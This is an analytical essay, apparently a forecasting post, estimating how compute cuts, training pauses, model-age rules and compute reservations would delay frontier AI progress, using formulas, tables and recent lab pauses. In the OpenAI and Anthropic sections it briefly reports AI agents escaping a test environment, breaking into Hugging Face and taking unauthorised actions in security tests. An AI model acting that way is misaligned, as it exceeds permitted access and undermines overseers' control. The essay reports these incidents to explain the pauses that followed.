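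Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran these rules through the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait there delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new AI. The delay is still short because research continues with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse.

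The AI Futures Project has proposed a much stricter rule, under which labs could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects this rule to allow faster progress than its proposed compute limits at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, partly because AI does more of the research at high levels. If the newest model raises research effort by 10% and an older one raises it by 5%, the rule slows the lab by about 5%. If the newest model multiplies research effort by eight and the older one doubles it, the rule cuts research to a quarter of its speed.

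The other reason is that a model of a given age is further behind when progress is fast. The table shows how far a lab's permitted model would trail its best one, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Minimum age | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year | At 140 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 4.6 | 23 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 6.9 | 35 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 21 | 105 |

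Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. A nine-month rule would then cut the length of the tasks that agents can handle to about a quarter at the first pace and about an eighteenth at the second. The last column applies only to the start of such a rule, since a lab that had to work with much weaker agents could not keep up that pace.

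The rule would therefore do little if AI contributes little to research, and a lot if AI is about to take over research. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage. The public would also get new models before the lab's own researchers could use them. The rule would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because auditors would have to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

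The slowdowns from an age limit and a compute cut partly overlap, so multiplying them would count some of the same delay twice. If a compute cut has already slowed a lab sixfold, from 14 points a year to 2.3, a nine-month-old model is less than two points behind the newest one.

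## Putting the estimate together and comparing it with published ones

Suppose the example lab loses nine tenths of its R&D compute for good and cuts experiments, agents and final training runs by the same proportion. The baseline is the same lab with all its chips, but with no further growth in compute or staff. Training then falls by a factor F of 10. If research slows by a factor k of 2.5 and the difficulty exponent b is 1, the formula derived earlier gives a long-run slowdown of

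N = F^(b/(1+b)) · k^(1/(1+b)) = 10^0.5 × 2.5^0.5 = 3.2 × 1.6 = 5

### Training and experiments separately

Because the formula is a product, setting k to 1 gives the slowdown for a lab that loses only training compute, and setting F to 1 gives it for a lab that loses only research compute. The split in the table is calculated from the model's equations and is not a published result.

| Difficulty exponent b | Tenfold cut to training only | Tenfold cut to experiments only | Both |
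|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

When b is 1, a lab that loses only training compute reaches any given capability with software 3.2 times as efficient as the baseline lab's, because it has had more time for research. The better software makes up for part of the lost training. A lab that loses only experiments reaches the same capability with software about 0.63 times as efficient as the baseline lab's, and makes up the difference with more training. Losing training compute matters more than losing experiments whenever b is above 0.4.

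The middle values suggested earlier for a large general-purpose lab, an elasticity of 0.5 and a b of 0.6, give 4.9.

### The first months are slower

A factor of 5 is too low for the period just after the cut. The next table shows a lab whose software and effective compute were both growing tenfold a year on the day of the cut, with k = 2.5 and b = 1.

| Time since the cut | Months the baseline lab needs for the same progress | Average slowdown so far |
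|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| 3 years | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 years | 22 | 5.5 |

Applying the long-run factor to the first year would overestimate the lab's progress, giving 2.4 months instead of 1.5. After the cut, the lab takes 38 months to reach a target that the baseline lab would reach in six, whereas the long-run factor gives 30.

### Restarts, limits on RL and AI agents

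An early restart takes 40 months instead of four. The average 6.4-fold slowdown already accounts for about 26 of those months, so an early restart adds the other 14 to the estimate. If the lab has a one-in-four chance of needing an early restart, the expected time to the six-month target rises from 38 months to 42.

The equations also assume that compute used for RL on old weights adds as much as compute used for any other training. If it adds only half as much, and the baseline lab avoids the problem by pretraining a new base model, the cut lab's useful training falls 20-fold. The long-run slowdown is then 7.1, and the six-month target is 58 months away. If RL on the saved model is instead twice as productive as the lab's average training, the slowdown is 3.5 and the target is 24 months away. An analyst shouldn't add the full penalty for weak RL to the penalty for a restart, since weak RL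 is a main reason to restart.

If AI agents do all the coding, research slows 3.8-fold, as calculated earlier, and the long-run factor becomes 6.2.

The slowdown could be even larger if compute and researchers are weak complements. Forethought calculates a ceiling on research speed of about 30 times today's pace. That ceiling is proportional to compute, so a tenfold cut lowers it to about three times today's pace. Research at a lab already close to its ceiling would slow nearly tenfold, and so would the lab's progress, whatever the value of b.

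The table changes one input at a time. Each target is the level that the baseline lab would reach in six months.

| Change to the central case | Long-run slowdown | Months to the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 38 |
| Difficulty exponent of 0.5 | 4.0 | 35 |
| Difficulty exponent of 2 | 6.3 | 43 |
| Research slows 1.8-fold | 4.2 | 34 |
| Research slows 5-fold | 7.1 | 49 |
| Software was improving threefold a year, not tenfold | 5.0 | 43 |
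| AI does all the coding | 6.2 | 45 |
| One-in-four chance of an early restart | 5.0 | 42 |
| Training on old weights adds twice as much | 3.5 | 24 |
| Training on old weights adds half as much | 7.1 | 58 |

The result depends most on how productive further training on old weights is, but the values "twice" and "half" are guesses, since nobody has published a measurement for a frontier lab. Among the inputs supported by some evidence, the response of research to experiment compute matters most. The long-run factor is 3.2 with low values for both that response and b, and 7.9 with high values for both, close to the simulations' range of 3.5 to 8. The pace of software progress has little effect here only because the table holds b fixed.

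### Moving chips into training

These figures all assume that the lab cuts every use of compute by the same proportion. Suppose instead that it had been using 10 of its 100 units for final training runs, and after the cut it puts 5 of its remaining 10 into them. Compute for final training runs then only halves, while compute for other research falls from 90 units to 5, an 18-fold cut. At an elasticity of 0.4, research slows 3.2-fold. With b at 1, the long-run slowdown is about 2.5-fold, half the central estimate.

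The gain from moving chips into training depends on b, and labs' budgets are weak evidence that b is much lower than 1. If b is 0.1, a proportional cut gives a slowdown of 2.8, and moving half the remaining chips into training makes it slightly worse, at 3.0. An elasticity measured on modest changes may also not hold for an 18-fold cut. A lab running so few experiments might not know what to put into its next training run.

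### Forecasts in which compute stops growing

A halt in compute growth is a different shock from a cut, and published forecasts of it use a different baseline. In the run of the standard AI Futures Model described earlier, the Automated Coder milestone arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the milestone moves to 2039, which makes the wait from 2027 about four times as long, and superintelligence takes more than five years after that.

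A hand calculation explains the factor of four:

1. Without the stop, experiment compute would grow two- to threefold a year. At an elasticity of 0.4, this alone raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year.
2. Growth in staff raises research effort by another factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year.
3. Compute therefore supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. After the stop, research effort grows only about 30% as fast as before.
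4. The pace of software progress drifts down towards 30% of normal, but this takes years. Over the first 12 years it averages about half.
5. Growth in training compute, which had supplied roughly half of overall progress, has stopped altogether. The other half continues at half speed, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its normal pace.

If growth stops at the start of 2029, the milestone moves only to March 2031. The wait from the start of 2029 rises from about 1.2 years to 2.2, so it less than doubles.

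Two more years of growth make such a difference because a lab that stops growing falls behind gradually, as the baseline lab adds chips. If the baseline lab's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, then when it reaches the milestone, a lab that stopped growing in 2029 has a third of its compute, and one that stopped in 2027 has about a nineteenth. Stopping in 2029 also slows less of the work, because most of it is already done by then.

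The later stop still lengthens the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.33 years to four, because by then the lab has gone several years without new chips. This is probably a slight underestimate, since the model leaves out AI's help in designing better hardware. A tenfold cut, by contrast, has its greatest effect on the first day.

### Time horizon in proportion to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a simpler rule. If compute grows half as fast, time horizon grows half as fast. Their derivation starts from two equations, here with S for software efficiency and b for the difficulty exponent as before:

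H = f(S·C)

S'/S ∝ X^λ / S^b

H is the time horizon, C is training compute, X is experiment compute, and λ measures how strongly research responds to experiments. f can be any smooth function. The argument has three steps.

1. If experiment compute grows steadily, software settles into steady growth as well. S^b must then grow as fast as X^λ, so S grows λ/b times as fast as X.
2. From 2019 to 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Both can hold only if each 1% increase in effective compute raised the horizon by the same percentage throughout. Call that percentage ε.
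3. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of H = ε · (1 + λ/b) · growth rate of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI. Together these give an exponent of 0.89 on R&D compute, so doubling all R&D compute eventually raises the time horizon by a factor of about 1.85. Almost half of that increase comes from better software that the extra experiments make possible.

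Leaving researchers out of the equations hardly changes the forecast, although it seems to overstate the role of chips. In an appendix that includes researchers, with OpenAI's staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

To test whether ε is constant, the paper compares models of different sizes within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training methods are nearly the same within a family, so differences in time horizon should come from compute. If ε is constant, the points for each family should lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, and all the lines should have the same slope. The data roughly fit this pattern. One common slope accounts for 91% of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. This rises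 to 95% after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data.

This is modest support, because most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and METR's task set was run on the Llama models less carefully than usual. The lines also flatten a little at the top, which may mean that extra compute helps less at larger sizes. The test concerns only the first equation. A straight line within a model family shows what more training compute does with given methods, but not how experiments produce better methods.

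Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In those projections, growth stays near the earlier trend until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that the slowdown delays models that complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

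Under the rule, a one-time cut delays progress but does not permanently slow it. If a lab lost nine tenths of its compute and then grew its compute at the old rate, its time horizon would end up 7.7 times shorter than without the cut. That is about three doublings, or 21 months at the old pace. Because the rule has the horizon drop on the day of the cut, it suits a lab that retrains from scratch better than one that keeps its model.

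If compute stops growing for good, the rule implies that time horizon eventually stops growing exponentially. This is compatible with the slowdown formula, because improvements keep getting harder to find with flat compute and staff, so the baseline lab slows too. A long-run factor of 5 means that the cut lab takes five times as long as this slowing baseline lab to make the same progress.

### What METR has measured since

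By design, the rule excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI does more and more of the research and speeds up progress without extra chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say their model holds only until such an acceleration begins, and it may begin within a year.

METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, about half the seven months assumed in the forecast. Under the proportional rule, compute growth would have had to rise from roughly fourfold a year to nearly 14-fold to cause this change by itself. Spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The likelier cause is help from AI, which METR credits for most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times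 in 2026.

At the current pace, the best public models would go from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027. This is well before the date in either of the paper's scenarios, including the one in which compute growth never slows, so the baseline has failed. The predicted delay hasn't been tested yet, because the slowdown in OpenAI's compute was not due until about 2028 and labs' compute has kept growing fast.

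The acceleration also doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because the agents behind it run on chips, and Anthropic's chip count quadrupled, or nearly did, in a year. A lab that had doubled its pace with AI could still slow down fivefold after losing nine tenths of its compute, although the delay in months would be half as long as it would be without the AI speedup.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

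The AI Futures Project proposal would impose a cut by law, reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for open safety research. Labs would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, so a lab that used it to improve capabilities would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research.

The group's projection starts the rule at the Automated Coder milestone and assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The effective share for capabilities is therefore 10%. For a lab that had been using half its compute for R&D, that is a fivefold cut. With b at 1 and an elasticity of 0.4, the long-run formula gives these slowdowns:

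| Benefit to capabilities from the safety share, as a share of all compute | Size of the cut | Long-run slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 5.0 |
| 5% (the group's assumption) | 5-fold | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3.3-fold | 2.3 |

As an illustration, the group supposes that getting from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work would take 1.5 years at full speed. A 3.1-fold slowdown would stretch this to 4.6 years if compute stayed constant. But the rule limits only the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D, so the amount still grows with the lab's total. If the total triples every year, capabilities R&D compute returns to its original level after about 18 months, though that is still only a fifth of what it would have been without the rule.

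The rule might also end early. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the US halted, so it expects that rules binding only US labs would gain at most about a year. If a 3.1-fold slowdown lasted one year, it would delay the lab by about eight months, or less if compute grew during that year.

Loopholes would make the real cut smaller. A lab could pay an outside company to run RL attempts on its models, count the work as serving a customer, and buy the graded results back as training data. It could also generate a large stock of training data before the rule took effect. The group would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Even with those bans, staff could keep making models cheaper to run.

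In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a milder version for the same group. In their example disclosure, capabilities R&D falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They think extra auditing could keep the error in such figures to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would matter much more under a 5% allowance than under a 20% one.

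Their estimate that a 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year also looks reasonable if compute keeps growing. A lab whose compute triples every year takes 16 months to make up for the 4.3-fold cut, so a lab that had to rebuild its model from scratch would fall roughly that far behind. A lab that keeps its trained model should lose somewhat less time.

Rules that leave a lab its chips have much smaller effects in the group's modelling. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the lab keeps researching during those weeks and has better methods when the run starts. Making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI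 research would postpone full automation of that research by about two months. It would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which is in line with the 126 days that Gould and Bostock found for superintelligence.

### Why the factors don't multiply

The forecasts differ in what happens to compute and in what they compare it with.

| Forecast | What changes | Baseline | Result |
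|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tenfold cut | R&D compute falls tenfold and stays there | Compute and staff stay flat at full size | Progress about 6 times slower |
| Growth stops in 2027 | Experiment and training compute stay flat | Compute keeps growing | Automated Coder in 2039 instead of 2030 |
| Growth stops in 2029 | Experiment and training compute stay flat | Compute keeps growing | Automated Coder in March 2031 instead of 2030 |
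| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | OpenAI's compute grows more slowly after about 2028 | Compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate | One-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Larsen and Dean | A 15% cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 | No cap | Intelligence explosion a year later |

If stopping growth slows progress fourfold, and a tenfold cut slows it sixfold compared with a lab that has stopped growing, then combining the first two rows would seem to give a 24-fold slowdown.

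That reasoning is valid only if the lab with flat compute has the same starting point, target and model in both comparisons. In the central case above, for example, a lab whose compute triples every year raises its effective compute tenfold in 11 months. A lab with flat compute needs 17.5 months, and a lab that has lost nine tenths of its compute needs 98. Stopping growth slows progress by a factor of 1.6 and the cut slows it by a further factor of 5.6, so multiplying the two gives the correct total of 8.9.

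The factors of 4 and 6 have no such middle case in common. The fourfold figure covers the years from 2027 to Automated Coder, and the sixfold figure covers progress from about that milestone onwards. In the first forecast, staff numbers keep growing and new methods apply to all past training, whereas in the second, staff numbers stay flat and new methods apply only to new training. To estimate what a tenfold cut does to a lab that would otherwise have kept growing, a forecaster has to run both cases in one model, from the same day to the same target.

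## Checking the estimate against real pauses and shortages

No frontier lab has reported losing most of its compute overnight, so there is no direct test of the sixfold estimate. But parts of the calculation can be checked against labs that have paused some of their training while keeping their chips, and against Chinese labs, which compete with far fewer chips than the American leaders.

| Case | What the lab went without | What it still had | What the case can test |
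|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | All its chips, and smaller-scale research | How much it matters to postpone one large run |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | RL on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned RL run for longer | All its chips, and smaller training runs | Whether a short gap in training shows up in later models |
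| Chinese labs | About fifteen sixteenths of the compute of the top US labs | Stronger rivals to learn from | How far behind a lasting shortage leaves a lab |

None of them shows how fast a leading lab improves in the months after a tenfold cut.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its securities filing of 26 October disclosed that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The filing also warned that safety measures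 could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. He also says Anthropic will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by January.

The AI Futures Project projects that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, assuming that R&D continues in this way. Lifland expects the 14-day wait before using new models for research to postpone those capabilities by two to four weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

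Two effects can shrink a six-week delay to a few days. One is that a run that starts later can use better methods and more chips. Suppose the run would have taken 120 days with the methods and chips available in November. If software efficiency rises threefold a year, six weeks of research make training 14% more efficient. If the company's supply of chips grows fourfold a year, it has 17% more chips after six weeks. The postponed run then needs only 90 days to produce an equally good model, which is ready 12 days late instead of 42. If software efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, the run takes 78 days and the model is ready on the original date.

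The other effect is that later training soon dwarfs whatever the lab missed. Suppose a lab does no final training for six weeks but continues its research at full speed. As in the earlier examples, its hardware is constant, and its software and effective compute were both growing tenfold a year when the pause began. Under E' = T·S, the missed training equals 30% of the effective compute the lab had at that point. A year later, the lab would have had ten times its starting total without the pause, so it is only 3% short of that level and reaches it about five days late.

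| When the lab would have reached the target without the pause | Delay from six weeks without final training |
|---|---|
| 3 months after the pause began | 25 days |
| 6 months | 15 days |
| 12 months | 5 days |
| 15 months | 2.7 days |
| 18 months | 1.5 days |

For a target about 15 months away, this simple calculation gives a delay within Lifland's range. His range comes from a fuller simulation, so the agreement shows only that a delay of a few days is plausible.

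Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a lab leads by three months and its next model arrives six weeks late, it loses half its lead at that point. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, which concerns capabilities that may be several rounds of training beyond the next model. A company can lose customers because of a delay in the spring even if the delay makes almost no difference to what AI can do a year later.

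Lifland thinks his estimate is slightly too low, and there are reasons to agree. The equation treats training as continuous, but a pretraining run produces a new base model only at the end. If RL on the old base model has nearly stopped helping, progress may have to wait until the run finishes. The lab's research agents also improve later than planned, which slows the research that was supposed to make up for the lost time.

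Anthropic is also moving staff to safety and security work. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models), and is now transferring more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If these moves take a tenth of the people who work on capabilities, and a 1% loss of labour slows research by 0.33%, as OpenAI's budget suggested, research would slow by 3.4%. Over a year, the lab would lose about 12 days of research, several times Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay. Anthropic's progress in 2027 will therefore reflect the staffing change as well as the late training run.

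Outsiders will struggle to measure either effect. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can observe the new one, though the company probably did postpone something, given the legal risk of a false statement in a securities filing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the real delay is shorter than six weeks.

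Anthropic's releases are inconclusive. It pretrained both Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, before the delay. The first model that the delay could affect will appear in 2027, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is too imprecise to detect a six-week delay.

### OpenAI's two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI stopped more kinds of work, though it also kept its chips. In July 2026, some of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

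OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When the company announced this on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many workloads for Astra, its next major model. OpenAI had judged on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Smaller training runs continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath (2026) that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment" while the large run was on hold.

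Altman said that new models were still due soon and that the training pause would affect more distant releases, according to 刘 (2026) in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

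We can't tell from these dates how much the pause slowed training. OpenAI withheld one model for safety reasons and suspended training of its most advanced models again in September, so the gaps between releases also depend on safety decisions. The calculation used for Anthropic implies that two weeks without any final training would delay a target six months away by less than five days. Holding back the largest run could cause a longer delay, because small RL runs may not use enough compute to reach the steep part of the curve. But OpenAI could use the same chips for experiments in the meantime, then start the large run with a better training recipe.

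Monitoring, which adds about 20% to compute use, is the closest thing to a compute cut in this episode. If the lab monitored all its work, each chip would do a sixth less useful work. Under the earlier rule of thumb that an F-fold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of F^0.7, this 1.2-fold cut would slow the lab by a factor of 1.14. Over a year, that would set the lab back by about a month and a half, much more than the two-week pause. The actual slowdown is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does.

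Anthropic had a similar pause in the summer, when it stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The company told Axios that it used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Some pretraining researchers switched to security work, and product teams stopped developing new features.

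Yet METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast that year as before, so a lab can evidently pause some of its training for several weeks and still make very fast progress. The pause may still have slowed progress, because METR's estimate covers about a year and is too uncertain to show a loss of a few weeks.

### What Chinese labs can show about a lasting shortage

Chinese labs have a larger shortage of chips than a tenfold cut would cause. The top US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) described in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this gap alone should put Chinese labs about 13 months behind. It estimates that they recover 6.5 of those months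 through distillation (here, training on the answers of US models).

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average lag of about seven months that Epoch AI measures. But Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and US labs often hold back their best models for months. ChinaTalk would add two months for this, which would make the true lag about nine months. In that case, either distillation recovers only about four months or the compute shortage accounts for more than 13. IFP also had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

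A lab with a sixteenth of the compute doesn't improve 16 times more slowly. If its compute grows at the same yearly rate as its rivals' and it uses equally good methods, it reaches every level of capability a fixed time after them:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A ratio of 16 and a lag of 13 months imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, roughly what a lab gets from quadrupling its hardware and tripling its software efficiency each year. The lag would be longer if Chinese labs had to discover every method themselves with fewer experiments. At an elasticity of 0.4 and a difficulty exponent of 1, their software would be about a third as efficient, and the lag would be about 18 months.

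A sudden cut has a different effect at first, because each month of training adds little to the saved model's total. The next table shows a leading lab that loses nine tenths of its compute, after which its remaining compute grows as fast as its rivals'. In this example, effective compute would grow 13-fold a year without the cut, and the lab's methods stay as good as everyone else's.

| Time since the cut | Progress, in months at the normal pace | Months behind where it would have been |
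|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 years | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 years | 25.2 | 10.8 |

In the first three months after the cut, the lab improves at less than a seventh of the normal pace. By the third year it is improving at almost the full pace again, but it is about 11 months behind. A lab that had always had a tenth of the compute would have been 11 months behind from the start.

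The Chinese labs therefore help to check the later rows of this table but not the early ones. They support the idea that a lab with far less compute can progress as fast as the leading labs while staying behind them, as long as its compute grows too. Their rapid progress doesn't show that a sudden cut would do little harm, because a lab that has kept a steady distance behind the leaders can still slow down when its compute is cut.

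Chinese labs also progress quickly partly because of the labs ahead of them. They copy answers from US models. ChinaTalk reports that a campaign by Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, mostly on software engineering and long tasks. They can also buy RL tasks and datasets for much less a few months after US labs paid full price, and skip ideas that others have already found useless. If US labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

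A leading lab that loses its chips has few of these advantages at first. It can still use published research and buy data, but it can't learn much from the answers of weaker models. The lab in the table would lose a three-month lead after about three and a half months, and only then would rivals have better models for it to learn from. If a law cut every leading lab's compute at once, no lab would be far enough ahead to help the others. IFP's estimate that Chinese labs can recover half of their lag therefore may not apply to a leading lab.

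Even followers may recover less in future. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99% by hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting attempts to copy them. It expects distillers to find ways around this. Customers can also still see what a coding agent does to their programs, and a lab can learn from those actions without seeing the reasoning, because a program can test the code.

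ChinaTalk notes that Chinese labs could soon lose access to the chips they rent abroad, which may provide a better test. If a lab lost most of its compute that way, its scores over the following year would show how quickly it improves with the compute it has left, although some of the improvement could come from learning from US models.

### Catching up after a pause

After a pause, a lab can resume improving at its old pace, or it can improve faster than usual for a while and recover some of the lost time. Which happens depends mostly on how much research the lab did during the pause, because better methods accumulate even when the lab isn't using them in a final training run.

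The next table compares three labs that do no final training for a year and then get all their compute back. Before the pause, their hardware is constant, and their software and effective compute grow tenfold a year. After the restart, their software improves at that pace again.

| Research during the year | Months behind at the restart | Six months later | A year later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
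| Full speed | 12 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 times slower | 12 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The lab that continued its research at full speed restarts with methods ten times as efficient, so the same chips add effective compute ten times as fast. It recovers more than ten of the twelve lost months within half a year. The lab that did no research resumes at its old pace, a full year behind. Anthropic's delay most resembles the first row, over a much shorter period. A deep cut in R&D compute is closer to the second row, because the lab has too few chips for most of its experiments.

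The second and third labs may do somewhat better than the table suggests. A lab whose software is behind can adopt what its rivals have published. It also faces easier problems than they do if improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The earlier formula for a temporary cut assumed the extreme case of catching up, in which the lab's methods return at once to where they would have been without the cut.

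But accumulated ideas are worth less than tested methods. A lab that has run only small experiments may have to spend the first months after the pause finding out which ideas work in a large model and which interfere with each other. A large training run also takes weeks, even with excellent methods, so the lab's best model may not improve until well after the restart. The quick recovery in the first row is therefore the most a lab could expect.

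Unused computing time doesn't add up in the same way, because a lab can't later recover the computation an idle chip could have done. If the rules allow it, the lab can save some of the benefit by using its chips during the pause to generate training data or run experiments. It also keeps any new chips that arrive during the pause. If its fleet triples in a year without training, the lab restarts with three times as many chips as before, the same number it would have had without the pause. A lab that lost its chips and gets back only its old fleet restarts with a third as many.

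A pause that stops only large training runs lets a lab keep improving its methods and accumulating chips, so capabilities could rise sharply when the pause ends. Limiting experiments as well reduces this jump, but some of it remains if the lab keeps buying chips.
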